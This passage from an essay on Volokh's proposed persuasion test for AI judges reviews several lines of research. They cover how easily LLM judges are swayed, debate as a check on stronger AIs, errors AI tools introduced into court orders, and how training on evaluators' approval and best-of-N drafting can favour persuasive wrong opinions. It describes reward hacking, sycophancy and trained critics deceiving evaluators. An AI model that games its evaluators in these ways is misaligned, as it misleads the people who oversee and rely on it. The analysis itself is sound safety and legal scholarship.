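In general, let q be the share of cases a judge gets right, s the chance that a correct opinion persuades an evaluator, and w the chance that a wrong one does. The judge's score is

q × s + (1 − q) × w = w + q × (s − w)

If s and w were the same for both authors, and s were larger than w, the more accurate judge would score higher, apart from chance. With the human judge's rates, the AI in the example would score only 74% and fail. Both rates have to be similar for the two authors, not just the margin between the rates. An AI that persuaded evaluators 95% of the time when right and 40% when wrong would have the same 55-point margin as the human judge but would still score 84%.

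At the human judge's persuasion rates, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers the share of opinions that persuade experts by only 5.5 points. An AI could make up that loss by writing a little more convincingly in every case, whether right or wrong.

To rule this out, organisers would have to measure how often evaluators accept wrong opinions. They could ask human judges and the AI to write the best opinion they can for the landlord who sent his list after 49 days, mix these opinions in with the rest, and count how many evaluators accept them. In the example, if nothing else changed, the AI would fail if evaluators accepted its wrong opinions less than 37.5% of the time. A wrong opinion written to order may be easier to spot than an honest mistake, so this method could underestimate the danger. Organisers could wait for honest mistakes instead, but a human judge who errs in one easy case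 in ten would need to decide 300 easy cases to make about 30 mistakes.

An AI built to Volokh's design may make convincing mistakes, because it issues whichever opinion it predicts will persuade the most evaluators. If its predictions are accurate, it chooses a wrong result only when the opinion for it would persuade more evaluators than the opinion for the right one. A human judge who is tired or in a hurry also makes mistakes that any careful reader would notice. Training the AI on evaluators' approval could make its mistakes even more convincing compared with a human judge's. But if experts reliably reject wrong opinions, the AI would rarely choose a wrong result.

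Nobody appears to have measured how reliably experts do this with whole judicial opinions. Their reliability may depend on how closely they read, as it did for the Polish examiners.

### How much advocates change an AI's decision

Nobody can calculate these rates for hard cases, but researchers can test whether a decision depends too much on something other than the merits, such as the advocates' skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Their main experiment had no human evaluators, but it is relevant to Volokh's proposal because his AI judge must also compare each side's arguments and choose the more persuasive.

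Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, which suggests that competent lawyers disagreed. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four large language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case. In each trial, an AI judge read a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always written by different advocates, and then named the winner. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and ran 24,000 trials.

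They assigned the advocates to sides at random. If an AI judge paid no attention to the quality of the arguments, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured how far a judge departed from this:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, the distance between 75% and 50%.

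Every AI judge was persuadable to some degree. Suttle and Lillis report that the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, although the highest score in their results corresponds to 70%. When they paired the strongest advocate, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with the weakest, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These figures are not error rates, because a judge should respond to good arguments, and in a hard case the better argument may deserve to win. But the facts and the law were the same whichever advocate appeared for a party. If an AI judge sided with the better advocate nine times in ten, a tenant would have good reason to care more about her lawyer than about her case. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle warns that such a judge gives an advantage to whoever can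 afford the best advocates.

Human judges may be just as easy to sway. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Volokh asks only that an AI do as well as the average human judge, so the results do not show that any of these models would fail his standard.

### When steadiness is a bad sign

An AI judge can seem hard to persuade either because it has formed its own view of the case or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and so chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two follow-up experiments that help separate these explanations.

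In the first follow-up, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The larger commercial models changed least, in 11% to 18% of trials. Ordinary inconsistency explains only part of the effect, since most of the models gave the same answer about nine times in ten when there were no arguments. The follow-up covered only one pair of advocates, so the range might differ for other pairs.

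The 58% figure is for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting, which had the lowest average persuadability in the main experiment. A judge that decided by coin toss would change its result only about half the time. GPT-5-nano had seemed independent because it was hardly evaluating the arguments.

The second follow-up compared giving AI judges arguments from both sides with giving them an argument from only one. Each judge first decided the case without arguments, then received one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of trials, and the other models in 29% to 93%. Some small models that had seemed hard to persuade when given both sides were among the easiest to persuade when given only one.

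Small changes in the set-up also had large effects. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the new argument, it changed its decision in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting. When the prompt also included its earlier answer, it changed its decision in 55% or 66%. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which matters less when two parties want opposite things.

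### Whether content or style persuaded

The stronger advocates' success would be less worrying if they won because they found better legal points. Suttle and Lillis looked for this in several ways but found only weak evidence.

Seeing the arguments from the real appeals helped advocates win, but not by much. The researchers first gave all the advocates summaries of the arguments that lawyers had made in those appeals. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summaries should have helped them catch up. The gap between advocates did narrow for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but only slightly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and showed the real arguments to only one copy. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, which would happen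 by chance about once in 256 times if the information made no difference. But its share of wins ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was significant on its own.

Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases, assuming that the models know more American law. The AI judges were usually easier to persuade in the American cases, which might mean that they were responding to legal points they recognised. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could be due to the particular cases used.

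Some AI judges' decisions varied with the number of arguments each side made, but not in a consistent direction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side with fewer arguments, while all four set-ups of the Qwen models favoured the side with more. The arguments were also difficult to count. Two research assistants counted them in 50 submissions and agreed on the count for only one submission, so Suttle and Lillis used a language model for the full count.

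### How little two law graduates agreed

In the study, two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of this agreement goes beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. If each graduate had chosen either argument about half the time at random, they would have agreed on about 90 pairs by luck. They actually agreed on ten more than that, out of a possible 90 more, so kappa is about 10/90, or 0.11. In the usual notation, where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

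κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) ≈ (0.556 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Suttle and Lillis report 0.116. The small difference arises because the graduates' actual preferences made chance agreement slightly less likely than one half.

If evaluators in a contest disagreed this much, the result would depend largely on who sat on the panel. A large panel would average out random differences in taste, but not a weakness most members shared, such as a liking for confident prose. Volokh's evaluators may well do better than the graduates, who were predicting what would persuade somebody else and had less experience than retired judges. The graduates were also comparing arguments for the same result, and readers who hardly agree on which of two arguments for the tenant is better may still agree that the tenant should win.

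Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, whereas neither graduate ranked it last. This is a problem for the scoring component in Volokh's design, because a language model that relied on its own reactions might be bad at predicting those of human experts.

### Whether better briefs win appeals

Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of practice. If he is right, polished writing should do little to help weak cases win on appeal. Several researchers have looked for a connection between how lawyers write briefs and who wins.

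Some studies have found little or no link between the quality of a brief's writing and the outcome. A 2011 study of 882 American appeal briefs by Long and Christensen found no significant relationship between readability and outcome, according to a publication on the website of the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome* reports that a study of the US Supreme Court by Pamela Corley and Adam Feldman suggests writing quality may matter less than some people had thought.

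Other studies did find connections between features of an appeal and its outcome, though not always the expected ones. Sisk and Heise, in *"Too Many Notes"?*, found that longer briefs by the appealing party were strongly correlated with success in civil appeals in one federal appeals court, even though judges often complain that briefs are too long. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, later studied three federal appeals courts and found no evidence that short briefs were more persuasive. Large law firms and large teams of lawyers did not seem to do better either, other things being equal, but there were signs that an experienced lead lawyer helped the party defending the original ruling. Schiess, in *Research on Legal Writing*, says the answer to whether studies show that good writing helps win appeals has moved "from no to kind of to yes".

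The null results are mildly encouraging for Volokh, because they suggest that an AI could not persuade experienced judges just by writing smoothly. But they are hard to interpret, because Long and Christensen measured readability by the length of words and sentences, and a brief that scores well on that measure can still be badly argued. The link between length and success may arise because lawyers with stronger appeals have more to write about, as when a client suffered five serious errors at trial rather than one. Good lawyers may also choose stronger cases, or take on harder ones. Suttle and Lillis avoided these problems by assigning advocates to sides at random, which is impossible in real appeals.

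These studies also leave out a feature of Volokh's contest, which is that evaluators reading an opinion might not have an opposing lawyer to point out its errors. In a contested appeal, every brief normally faces a brief from the other side. If the landlord's lawyer writes beautifully about an exception that is not in the statute, the tenant's lawyer will point that out to the court. Appeal judges may therefore resist good writing partly because an opponent helps them.

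### What happens when an opponent can reply

AI safety researchers have studied whether an opponent helps people check the work of systems that know more than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers before a less capable evaluator, who may be a person or a weaker model. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

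The early results depended on who had access to the evidence. In 2022, short debates about the answers to reading questions failed to improve evaluators' accuracy. Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported better results from debates in which the debaters could read a text that the evaluators could not. Debates between strong models helped weaker evaluators find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. This is the finding most favourable to Volokh, because persuasion and truth increased together, but every debater faced an opponent. Another 2024 study found that when nobody had access to a hidden text, debate did not consistently outperform letting evaluators answer alone. Legal evaluators who have the full case file are closer to that situation. A 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found that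 when debaters take turns, evaluators can favour whoever speaks second.

In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people recruited online on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Participants chose between two statements and then read an exchange. In one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. In another, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

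This supports the idea that people need to hear a reply, but less strongly than it may seem. The percentages imply only about 90 people in the first group and 80 in the second, so the nine-point gap at the end could be chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Even after a debate, participants were right only slightly more often than if they had flipped a coin. However, more confident participants were more likely to be right. In a larger sample that included people from a group-discussion condition, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Organisers of a legal contest could also ask evaluators how sure they are.

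Debate did not reliably help AI evaluators. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates, though this may have been chance. With a single advocate, it fell from 84% to 77%, which was probably a real decline.

Carro and colleagues also had AI evaluators discuss the debates in panels, after telling some of them to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, members of the minority abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time and the wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority members abandoned the wrong answer more often (27.8%) than the right one (11.1%). A correct argument therefore had no automatic advantage, and whether it prevailed depended partly on the makeup of the panel.

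### Opponents who mislead

An opponent can also persuade an evaluator to reject a correct answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker model would approve, using problems whose answers a program could check. Without a critic, the weaker model's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The weaker model stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer when a critic could attack each solution first.

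The critic raised the best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on correct answers. It also kept accuracy from falling as training continued. That could matter more than the two-point improvement in law, where developers often have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

But the critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the weaker model was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training probably leads the players to deceive the evaluator unless designers restrict them. They cite a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues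 found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the evaluator at recognising wrong answers.

Courts have similar safeguards, including page limits and possible penalties for lawyers who invent objections. But an opponent who knows less than the judge adds little, and many people go to court without a lawyer.

### Reading an opinion alone

In Volokh's contest, evaluators say whether each opinion persuaded them, and as he describes it, nobody replies to the opinions. This makes it more like the experiments with a single advocate than a debate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Volokh, because Carro and colleagues made the single advocate defend a false statement half the time, whereas a judge tries to choose the right result. Judicial opinions also usually discuss the losing side's arguments, but the author decides which of those arguments to mention and how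 strong to make them look.

Reading the other opinions may help evaluators recognise a wrong one. If each evaluator reads all eleven opinions in the deposit case, and ten point out that 49 days is more than 30, the eleventh will have trouble convincing anyone that the landlord should keep the money. An AI's wrong opinions would then probably persuade far less than 60% of the time in easy cases. This protection would disappear if, to save money, organisers gave each evaluator only a few opinions. It would also be weaker for subtle errors, because the other authors wrote without seeing the mistaken opinion and could not explain what was wrong with it.

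Organisers could have evaluators read a short critique by a lawyer for the losing side after each opinion, human or AI, before reporting whether the opinion persuaded them. Suppose that, in the worked example, these critiques reduced the AI's success with wrong opinions from 60% to 35% and changed nothing else. The AI's overall score would drop from 84% to 79%, just below the human judge's 79.5%, so the AI would fail.

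The critiques would need a word limit, and lawyers of similar ability would have to write them for both kinds of author. Organisers should also try the procedure on easy cases first, to check that the critiques turn evaluators against wrong opinions much more often than against correct ones.

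## How well lawyers and judges catch errors in fluent legal writing

If Volokh is right that experienced judges discard bad arguments on their own, evaluators would have less need of critics. Some evidence on whether he is right comes from orders that several American judges have issued since 2024 with errors that AI tools made or probably made. Nobody seriously disputes that they were errors. The orders show who missed these errors and who found them, but not how often judges miss such errors, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

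### Two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case involving the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out mistakes in it, and Neals withdrew it. Neals (2025) later explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules and without telling anyone. An early draft then went onto the public record without the usual review, which includes a citation check.

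Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order with similar errors that July, temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools and colleges. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also attributed four phrases to the statute that are not in it. The lawyers defending the law for the state reported the errors two days later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes both judges' errors together and also lists fake quotations attributed to defendants.

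Wingate (2025) also blamed a draft that had skipped review. If the two judges are right, these errors are better evidence about office procedure than about judges' ability to spot bad arguments, since neither letter says that the judge read the draft before it went out. Both judges were answering Senator Charles Grassley, whose own letter to Neals about citation mistakes contains one, in a footnote that cites Neals's case but names Wingate as the judge.

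### The correction that needed correcting

The next error in the Mississippi case is harder to blame on a skipped review. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version, but it still cited a nonexistent federal appeals court decision. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation in July 2025. In his October letter, Wingate promised that a second clerk would review every draft and that staff would print out every cited case, but he did not mention the remaining fake citation. By then he had issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order.

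The fake citation came to light at oral argument, according to the appeal court's opinion as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). On 22 October 2026, the court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge. Wingate's staff had known that the first order contained made-up material, so they had good reason to look up each authority in the second, and looking up the fake one would have exposed it.

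The appeal court also accused Wingate of misreading Supreme Court precedent. Lawyers can argue about whether he did, whereas anyone with a legal database can confirm that a case does not exist. Two of the three appeal judges signed the court's reasons, and the third joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case.

### Orders that lawyers drafted for the judge

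Two Georgia cases are better evidence of how well judges catch errors in what they read, because in both a judge adopted an order that one side's lawyer had apparently written. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders.

In the first, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce. Her husband had notified her of the lawsuit only by publishing a notice, and she said he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, replied with seven case citations, none of which appears to be real. In May 2024, Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith signed an order that rejected Shahid's request and cited two of those cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

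Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases on appeal. Lynch did not respond to the point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her appeal brief were also bad. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. It made no finding about how the cases got into the order. The court would normally have presumed that the trial judge followed the law, because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. The invented cases defeated that presumption, which might have protected a poor ruling that cited real cases.

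In the second case, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request, and did not verify the citations. The trial court largely adopted her order in September 2025. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared the proposed and adopted versions and found that the order had shrunk from 37 pages to 33 but had the same number of citations, so someone had apparently edited the text without checking them.

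This time the opposing lawyer also missed the errors. At oral argument in March 2026, the chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court listed at least five citations to cases that don't exist and at least five more to cases that didn't support the point. Payne's lawyer apologised and admitted he sometimes doesn't read all the cases his opponent cites. Leslie later identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court briefs. In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court suspended her from practising before it for six months and directed the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers.

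None of the three appeal courts decided that the underlying result was wrong. Shahid may have received proper notice, Payne may not deserve a new trial, and the Mississippi law may be unconstitutional. So an evaluator could catch an invented case and still count as persuaded, because she may agree with the result. A court that wants accurate citations would have to require them separately.

### What a reader has to do to find an error

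Errors in an opinion differ in how much work it takes to expose them. The tenant's deposit case can supply an example of each kind:

| Error | Example | What exposes it | Can an evaluator who has only the opinion catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority or fact | A precedent on late notices that does not exist | Looking it up in a database or the case file | Only if she knows the area well enough to be suspicious |
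| Misdescribed precedent | A real insurance case, presented as a ruling about tenants | Reading the case | Only if she remembers the case |
| Omitted authority or fact | No mention of an amendment that extended the deadline to 60 days | Researching the law and reading the whole file | Only if she already knows what is missing |
| Unsound inference | "The tenant read the text message, so the statute does not require a letter" | Thinking the argument through | Yes, although other experts may disagree with her |

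Checking for an invented case takes little skill. In July 2026, a federal judge in Michigan did not accept a government lawyer's citation to *Taylor v. Hott*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces the judge's explanation that the cited page belonged to an opinion about commercial arbitration, no case of that name turned up in the relevant court, and no federal case contained the quoted words.

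Misdescribed cases take longer to find than fictitious ones because the decision is real and someone has to read it. Of the 11 bad citations in Lynch's appeal brief, seven were to fictitious cases and four to real cases unrelated to the point. A program that only checked whether each case existed would have passed those four.

Expertise provides some protection against invented cases. Lynch cited a fictitious 2009 decision to support her request for legal fees on appeal, but Georgia's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute she relied on doesn't allow such fees. A judge who knew this would have been suspicious before looking anything up. But if the invented case had stated the law correctly, the judge would have had no reason to suspect it from its holding.

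Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, since nothing on the page prompts the reader to search. An evaluator who reads several opinions in the same case can spot them more easily, because one author may mention an amendment that another left out.

A panel of retired judges reading only the opinions would therefore be best placed to catch unsound inferences. Volokh's confidence in them is most plausible for this kind of error, which can't be found by looking something up. But the errors in the Georgia orders were mostly of the first two kinds, and years of listening to advocates don't help a reader guess that a well-formatted citation refers to a case that doesn't exist. Known cases probably make these errors look more common relative to unsound inferences than they are, because it is easy to prove that a case was invented, while a weak inference by an AI looks much like one by a person.

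Organisers could give evaluators a legal database and the case file, but checking everything would take a long time. If each of the 110 opinions in Volokh's contest cited 20 cases, one evaluator would need 110 hours just to confirm that the cases exist, at three minutes per lookup. Reading the relevant part of each case, at 20 minutes apiece, would take more than 700 hours. It would be better for the organisers to check the citations once and give every evaluator the results.

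### Measuring how many errors readers catch

Court orders and most blind trials of AI writing can't show what share of errors readers catch. The law professors in the Stanford study flagged answers they thought misleading, but their flags don't show how many they missed. The Polish examiners found serious errors in fluent legal writing, but only on closer reading, and they were marking just three texts against official criteria.

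To measure detection properly, organisers would plant known errors in otherwise sound opinions. They might hide 25 errors of each kind and record how many the evaluators found, how long they took, and how often they objected to correct passages. If evaluators found 20 of the unsound inferences but only three of the invented cases, the organisers would know not to rely on them to check whether cited cases exist. They should plant errors in opinions by both humans and AI, since readers may be less alert to errors in one style than in the other.

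Unlike an evaluator who reads a finished opinion, a judge who reviews an AI's draft may have worked with the AI on it, and this can influence her. The law professor Richard Re cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. He infers that a tool with skewed recommendations could bias a judge. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because writing with an assistant differs from deciding a case.

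### When good writing becomes cheap

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, argues that legal practice rests on the assumption that persuasion is scarce and costly. Lawyers train for years, and each new case takes them time. Fighting a case when the law is plainly against you is therefore expensive, and most people don't try. If AI makes strong legal writing cheap for everyone, that deterrent weakens. Re thinks some cases that now look easy could then look like toss-ups, because the side with the worse argument could produce arguments sophisticated enough to confuse the court.

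When AI makes opinions easier to write, a well-argued opinion also becomes weaker evidence that its result can be justified. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they start to justify a result, cannot make the argument work and change their minds. Re expects this to happen less often with AI, which can produce a plausible opinion for almost any view.

An invented example shows how strong that evidence could be. Suppose human judges decide 80 of 100 cases correctly. They write good opinions in 64 of those 80 cases but in only eight of the 20 they get wrong, because wrong results are harder to defend. Of the 72 good opinions, 64 (89%) reach the right result, so a reader who sees a good opinion can be more confident in the result than the judges' overall record of 80% would justify. Now suppose an AI also decides 80 cases correctly but writes a good opinion in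 all 100. Only 80% of its good opinions reach the right result, so seeing one gives the reader no more reason for confidence than the AI's overall record does.

This weakens Volokh's argument that retired judges' experience will protect them. They formed their habits in courts where bad arguments were often badly made, and those habits may not work on a writer that is equally fluent on both sides. Volokh's AI judge is designed to write this way, since it drafts the best opinion it can for every possible result. In a blind contest, evaluators could not choose to trust the AI's good writing less, because they would not know which opinions it wrote.

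Re suggests that readers who can no longer distinguish sound reasoning from mere rhetoric might stop reading opinions and rely instead on who wrote them, what trusted commentators thought of them and their likely consequences. The persuasion test deliberately removes the author's name, and the evaluators have no commentators to consult. They would have only the text, which Re expects to lose its value as evidence.

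Re's argument is a prediction, and he considers other outcomes. Competing AIs might produce the best possible argument for each side, making the right answer clear, or different groups of readers might each become more confident in the side they already favoured. He also assumes that the benefits of better writing eventually diminish and that even the best AI text won't control readers' minds. He points out that law clerks already draft most American judicial opinions, so good writing was never a perfect guide.

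### Cheaper checking and motivated opponents

One reply to Re is that AI also makes checking easier. He raises this himself in a footnote, suggesting that AI readers might counteract AI writers by picking out the facts and arguments that matter to a judge. Software can look up thousands of citations quickly, and both Neals and Wingate already had citation-checking tools with AI features. Each says that the faulty draft never went through the review that included them.

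This reply is strong for invented authorities, which ought to become rare in any court that always runs the check. It is weaker for unsound inferences, because a judge who asks a second AI whether an argument works must then decide whether to believe its answer. Re adds that such tools would put even more distance between human authors and the texts humans read.

Opponents caught most of the errors in the orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew, and in Shahid's case. They had good reason to look, since an invented precedent in the other side's favour is a strong ground for complaint. But having a reason to look doesn't guarantee that an opponent will. Payne's lawyer had a client facing life in prison and still missed at least five fictitious cases. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that in another Mississippi dispute, over a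 lawyer's fees, attorneys on both sides filed AI-invented citations, which were exposed only by a review of the briefs. Two of the lawyers had signed filings they had not reviewed.

Evaluators in a contest have even less reason to look for errors than these lawyers did, because they lose nothing if a wrong opinion persuades them. Organisers who add critics for the losing side could pay them for each error that an independent check confirms. The payment should be larger for a misdescribed precedent or an important omission than for an invented case, which software can find on its own.

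## What happens when an AI judge is trained to win evaluators' approval

The errors in those court orders came, as far as anyone knows, from general-purpose tools that nobody had trained to write opinions a judge would accept. Developers who followed Volokh's plan would train an AI to do that. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, would expect such training to make the AI's errors harder to catch. They rely on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises for the measure.

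Retired judges' approval may be a good sign of legal correctness when human judges wrote the opinions, since those judges were trying to decide cases and had never practised winning the panel's approval. But a language model could write many different opinions in any case, and some would win approval despite reaching the wrong result. A human judge rarely writes one of these by chance. A system that searches for opinions the panel will approve finds these wrong ones more often the harder it searches, even if nobody meant it to deceive. The panel's good record with human opinions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge the AI's.

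Developers would first train Volokh's AI judge to write persuasive opinions. In every case, the judge would then draft an opinion for each possible result and issue the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The component that would score the drafts for persuasiveness closely resembles a reward model, which scores answers in preference training.

### From ratings to a trained judge

To train a judge on approval, developers could ask retired judges which of two opinions in the same case is more persuasive, and fit a reward model to their choices. In the usual version, the scores r of opinions A and B predict those choices like this:

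P(evaluator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead means that 73% of evaluators prefer A, and a two-point lead means 88%.

The developers then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what this step would ideally produce (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training):

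new chance of an opinion ∝ old chance × e^(βr)

Here β is how strongly the developers train the judge to favor higher-scoring opinions. If two opinions start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, training makes it 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 3.

This procedure can reward omissions. If an amendment extended the landlord's deadline to 60 days and most evaluators have never heard of it, an opinion for the tenant wins just as much approval in training if it leaves the amendment out. If explaining the amendment also makes for dull reading, training will favour opinions that omit the explanation.

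The reward model can also mispredict evaluators' ratings, because it learns from a limited number of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that optimizing for higher scores eventually makes a model's output worse by the standard the scores were supposed to represent. This happened both when the researchers trained the model and when they picked the highest-scoring of several outputs.

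How soon it happens depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is how far the developers let the trained model move from the original. Raising K beyond about log M gains nothing and risks doing harm. Extra data helps very slowly, since doubling an improvement that data had limited would mean quadrupling log M. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that takes roughly a trillion. Retired judges can't supply ratings on anything like that scale, so developers could easily push too far.

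Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. But a large AI model supplied the preferences, and the experiment treated that model's scores as correct. The results therefore show only how closely a reward model matches its raters. More ratings would improve that match but wouldn't correct any mistake about the law that the raters share.

### A hundred drafts for each side

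Even a reward model whose scores exactly matched the evaluators' reactions could lead Volokh's program to the wrong result. Suppose the scores for drafts on each side follow a bell curve. Drafts for the correct result average 70, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Drafts for the wrong result average 60, because there is less to be said for it. But their standard deviation is 20, because they may overstate a precedent or skip an awkward fact, which is sometimes very persuasive and sometimes looks absurd.

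If the program writes one draft for each side, the wrong result scores higher about a third of the time. The gap between the two drafts averages 10 points in favour of the correct result, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22, so it often goes the other way. If the program instead writes many drafts for each side and keeps the best, the expected scores are:

| Drafts per side | Best draft for the correct result | Best draft for the wrong result (spread 20) | Best draft for the wrong result (spread 10) |
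|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | 70 |
| 10 | 85 | 91 | 75 |
| 100 | 95 | 110 | 85 |

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That adds 25 points to the best argument for the correct result and 50 to the best argument for the wrong one, which then wins about 96% of the time. A human judge who tries two or three versions of each argument would still usually get this case right, but a program can write a hundred versions in minutes.

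The conclusion depends on the wrong drafts having the wider spread. If both spreads are 10, the correct result stays ten points ahead on average, however many drafts the program writes. Writing more drafts then makes the program more reliable, because the wrong result wins 24% of the time with one draft each but only about 5% with a hundred. Having no upper limit on scores matters much less. If scores were capped at 100, the best wrong draft would reach the cap about nine times in ten, and the best correct draft about one time in eight.

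Nobody appears to have measured these spreads for judicial opinions. They could well be equal in the simplest cases, since evaluators with the case file would reject any draft that treated 49 days as less than 30. An AI willing to overstate precedents might also do so for the correct result. A wider spread is more plausible where the answer depends on a long record or a dozen precedents that evaluators are unlikely to reread. Developers could find out by having the program write 100 drafts for each side in cases with known answers. They would have to compare the best drafts, because the averages would look reassuring whether or not the spreads were equal.

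A formula from Shapira and colleagues shows why averages tell so little. If a program picks the highest-scoring of N drafts from a single pool, the share of wrong results changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a correct one, U is the proportion of drafts that score no higher, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when wrong drafts tend to have high values of U^(N−1). With N at 100, a draft that beats 99% of the others has a value of 0.37, while one that beats 90% has a value of 0.00003. So almost everything depends on which result is more common among the top few drafts.

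Theoretical work on Goodhart's law also finds that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that the law has only a very weak effect when those errors follow a bell curve, but that optimising the measure can work against the goal when extreme errors are frequent. The drafting example goes badly even with bell-curve errors because the errors are larger when the result is wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) stresses this kind of link between the errors and the goal. In one of its cases, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero.

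### When training on approval misled evaluators

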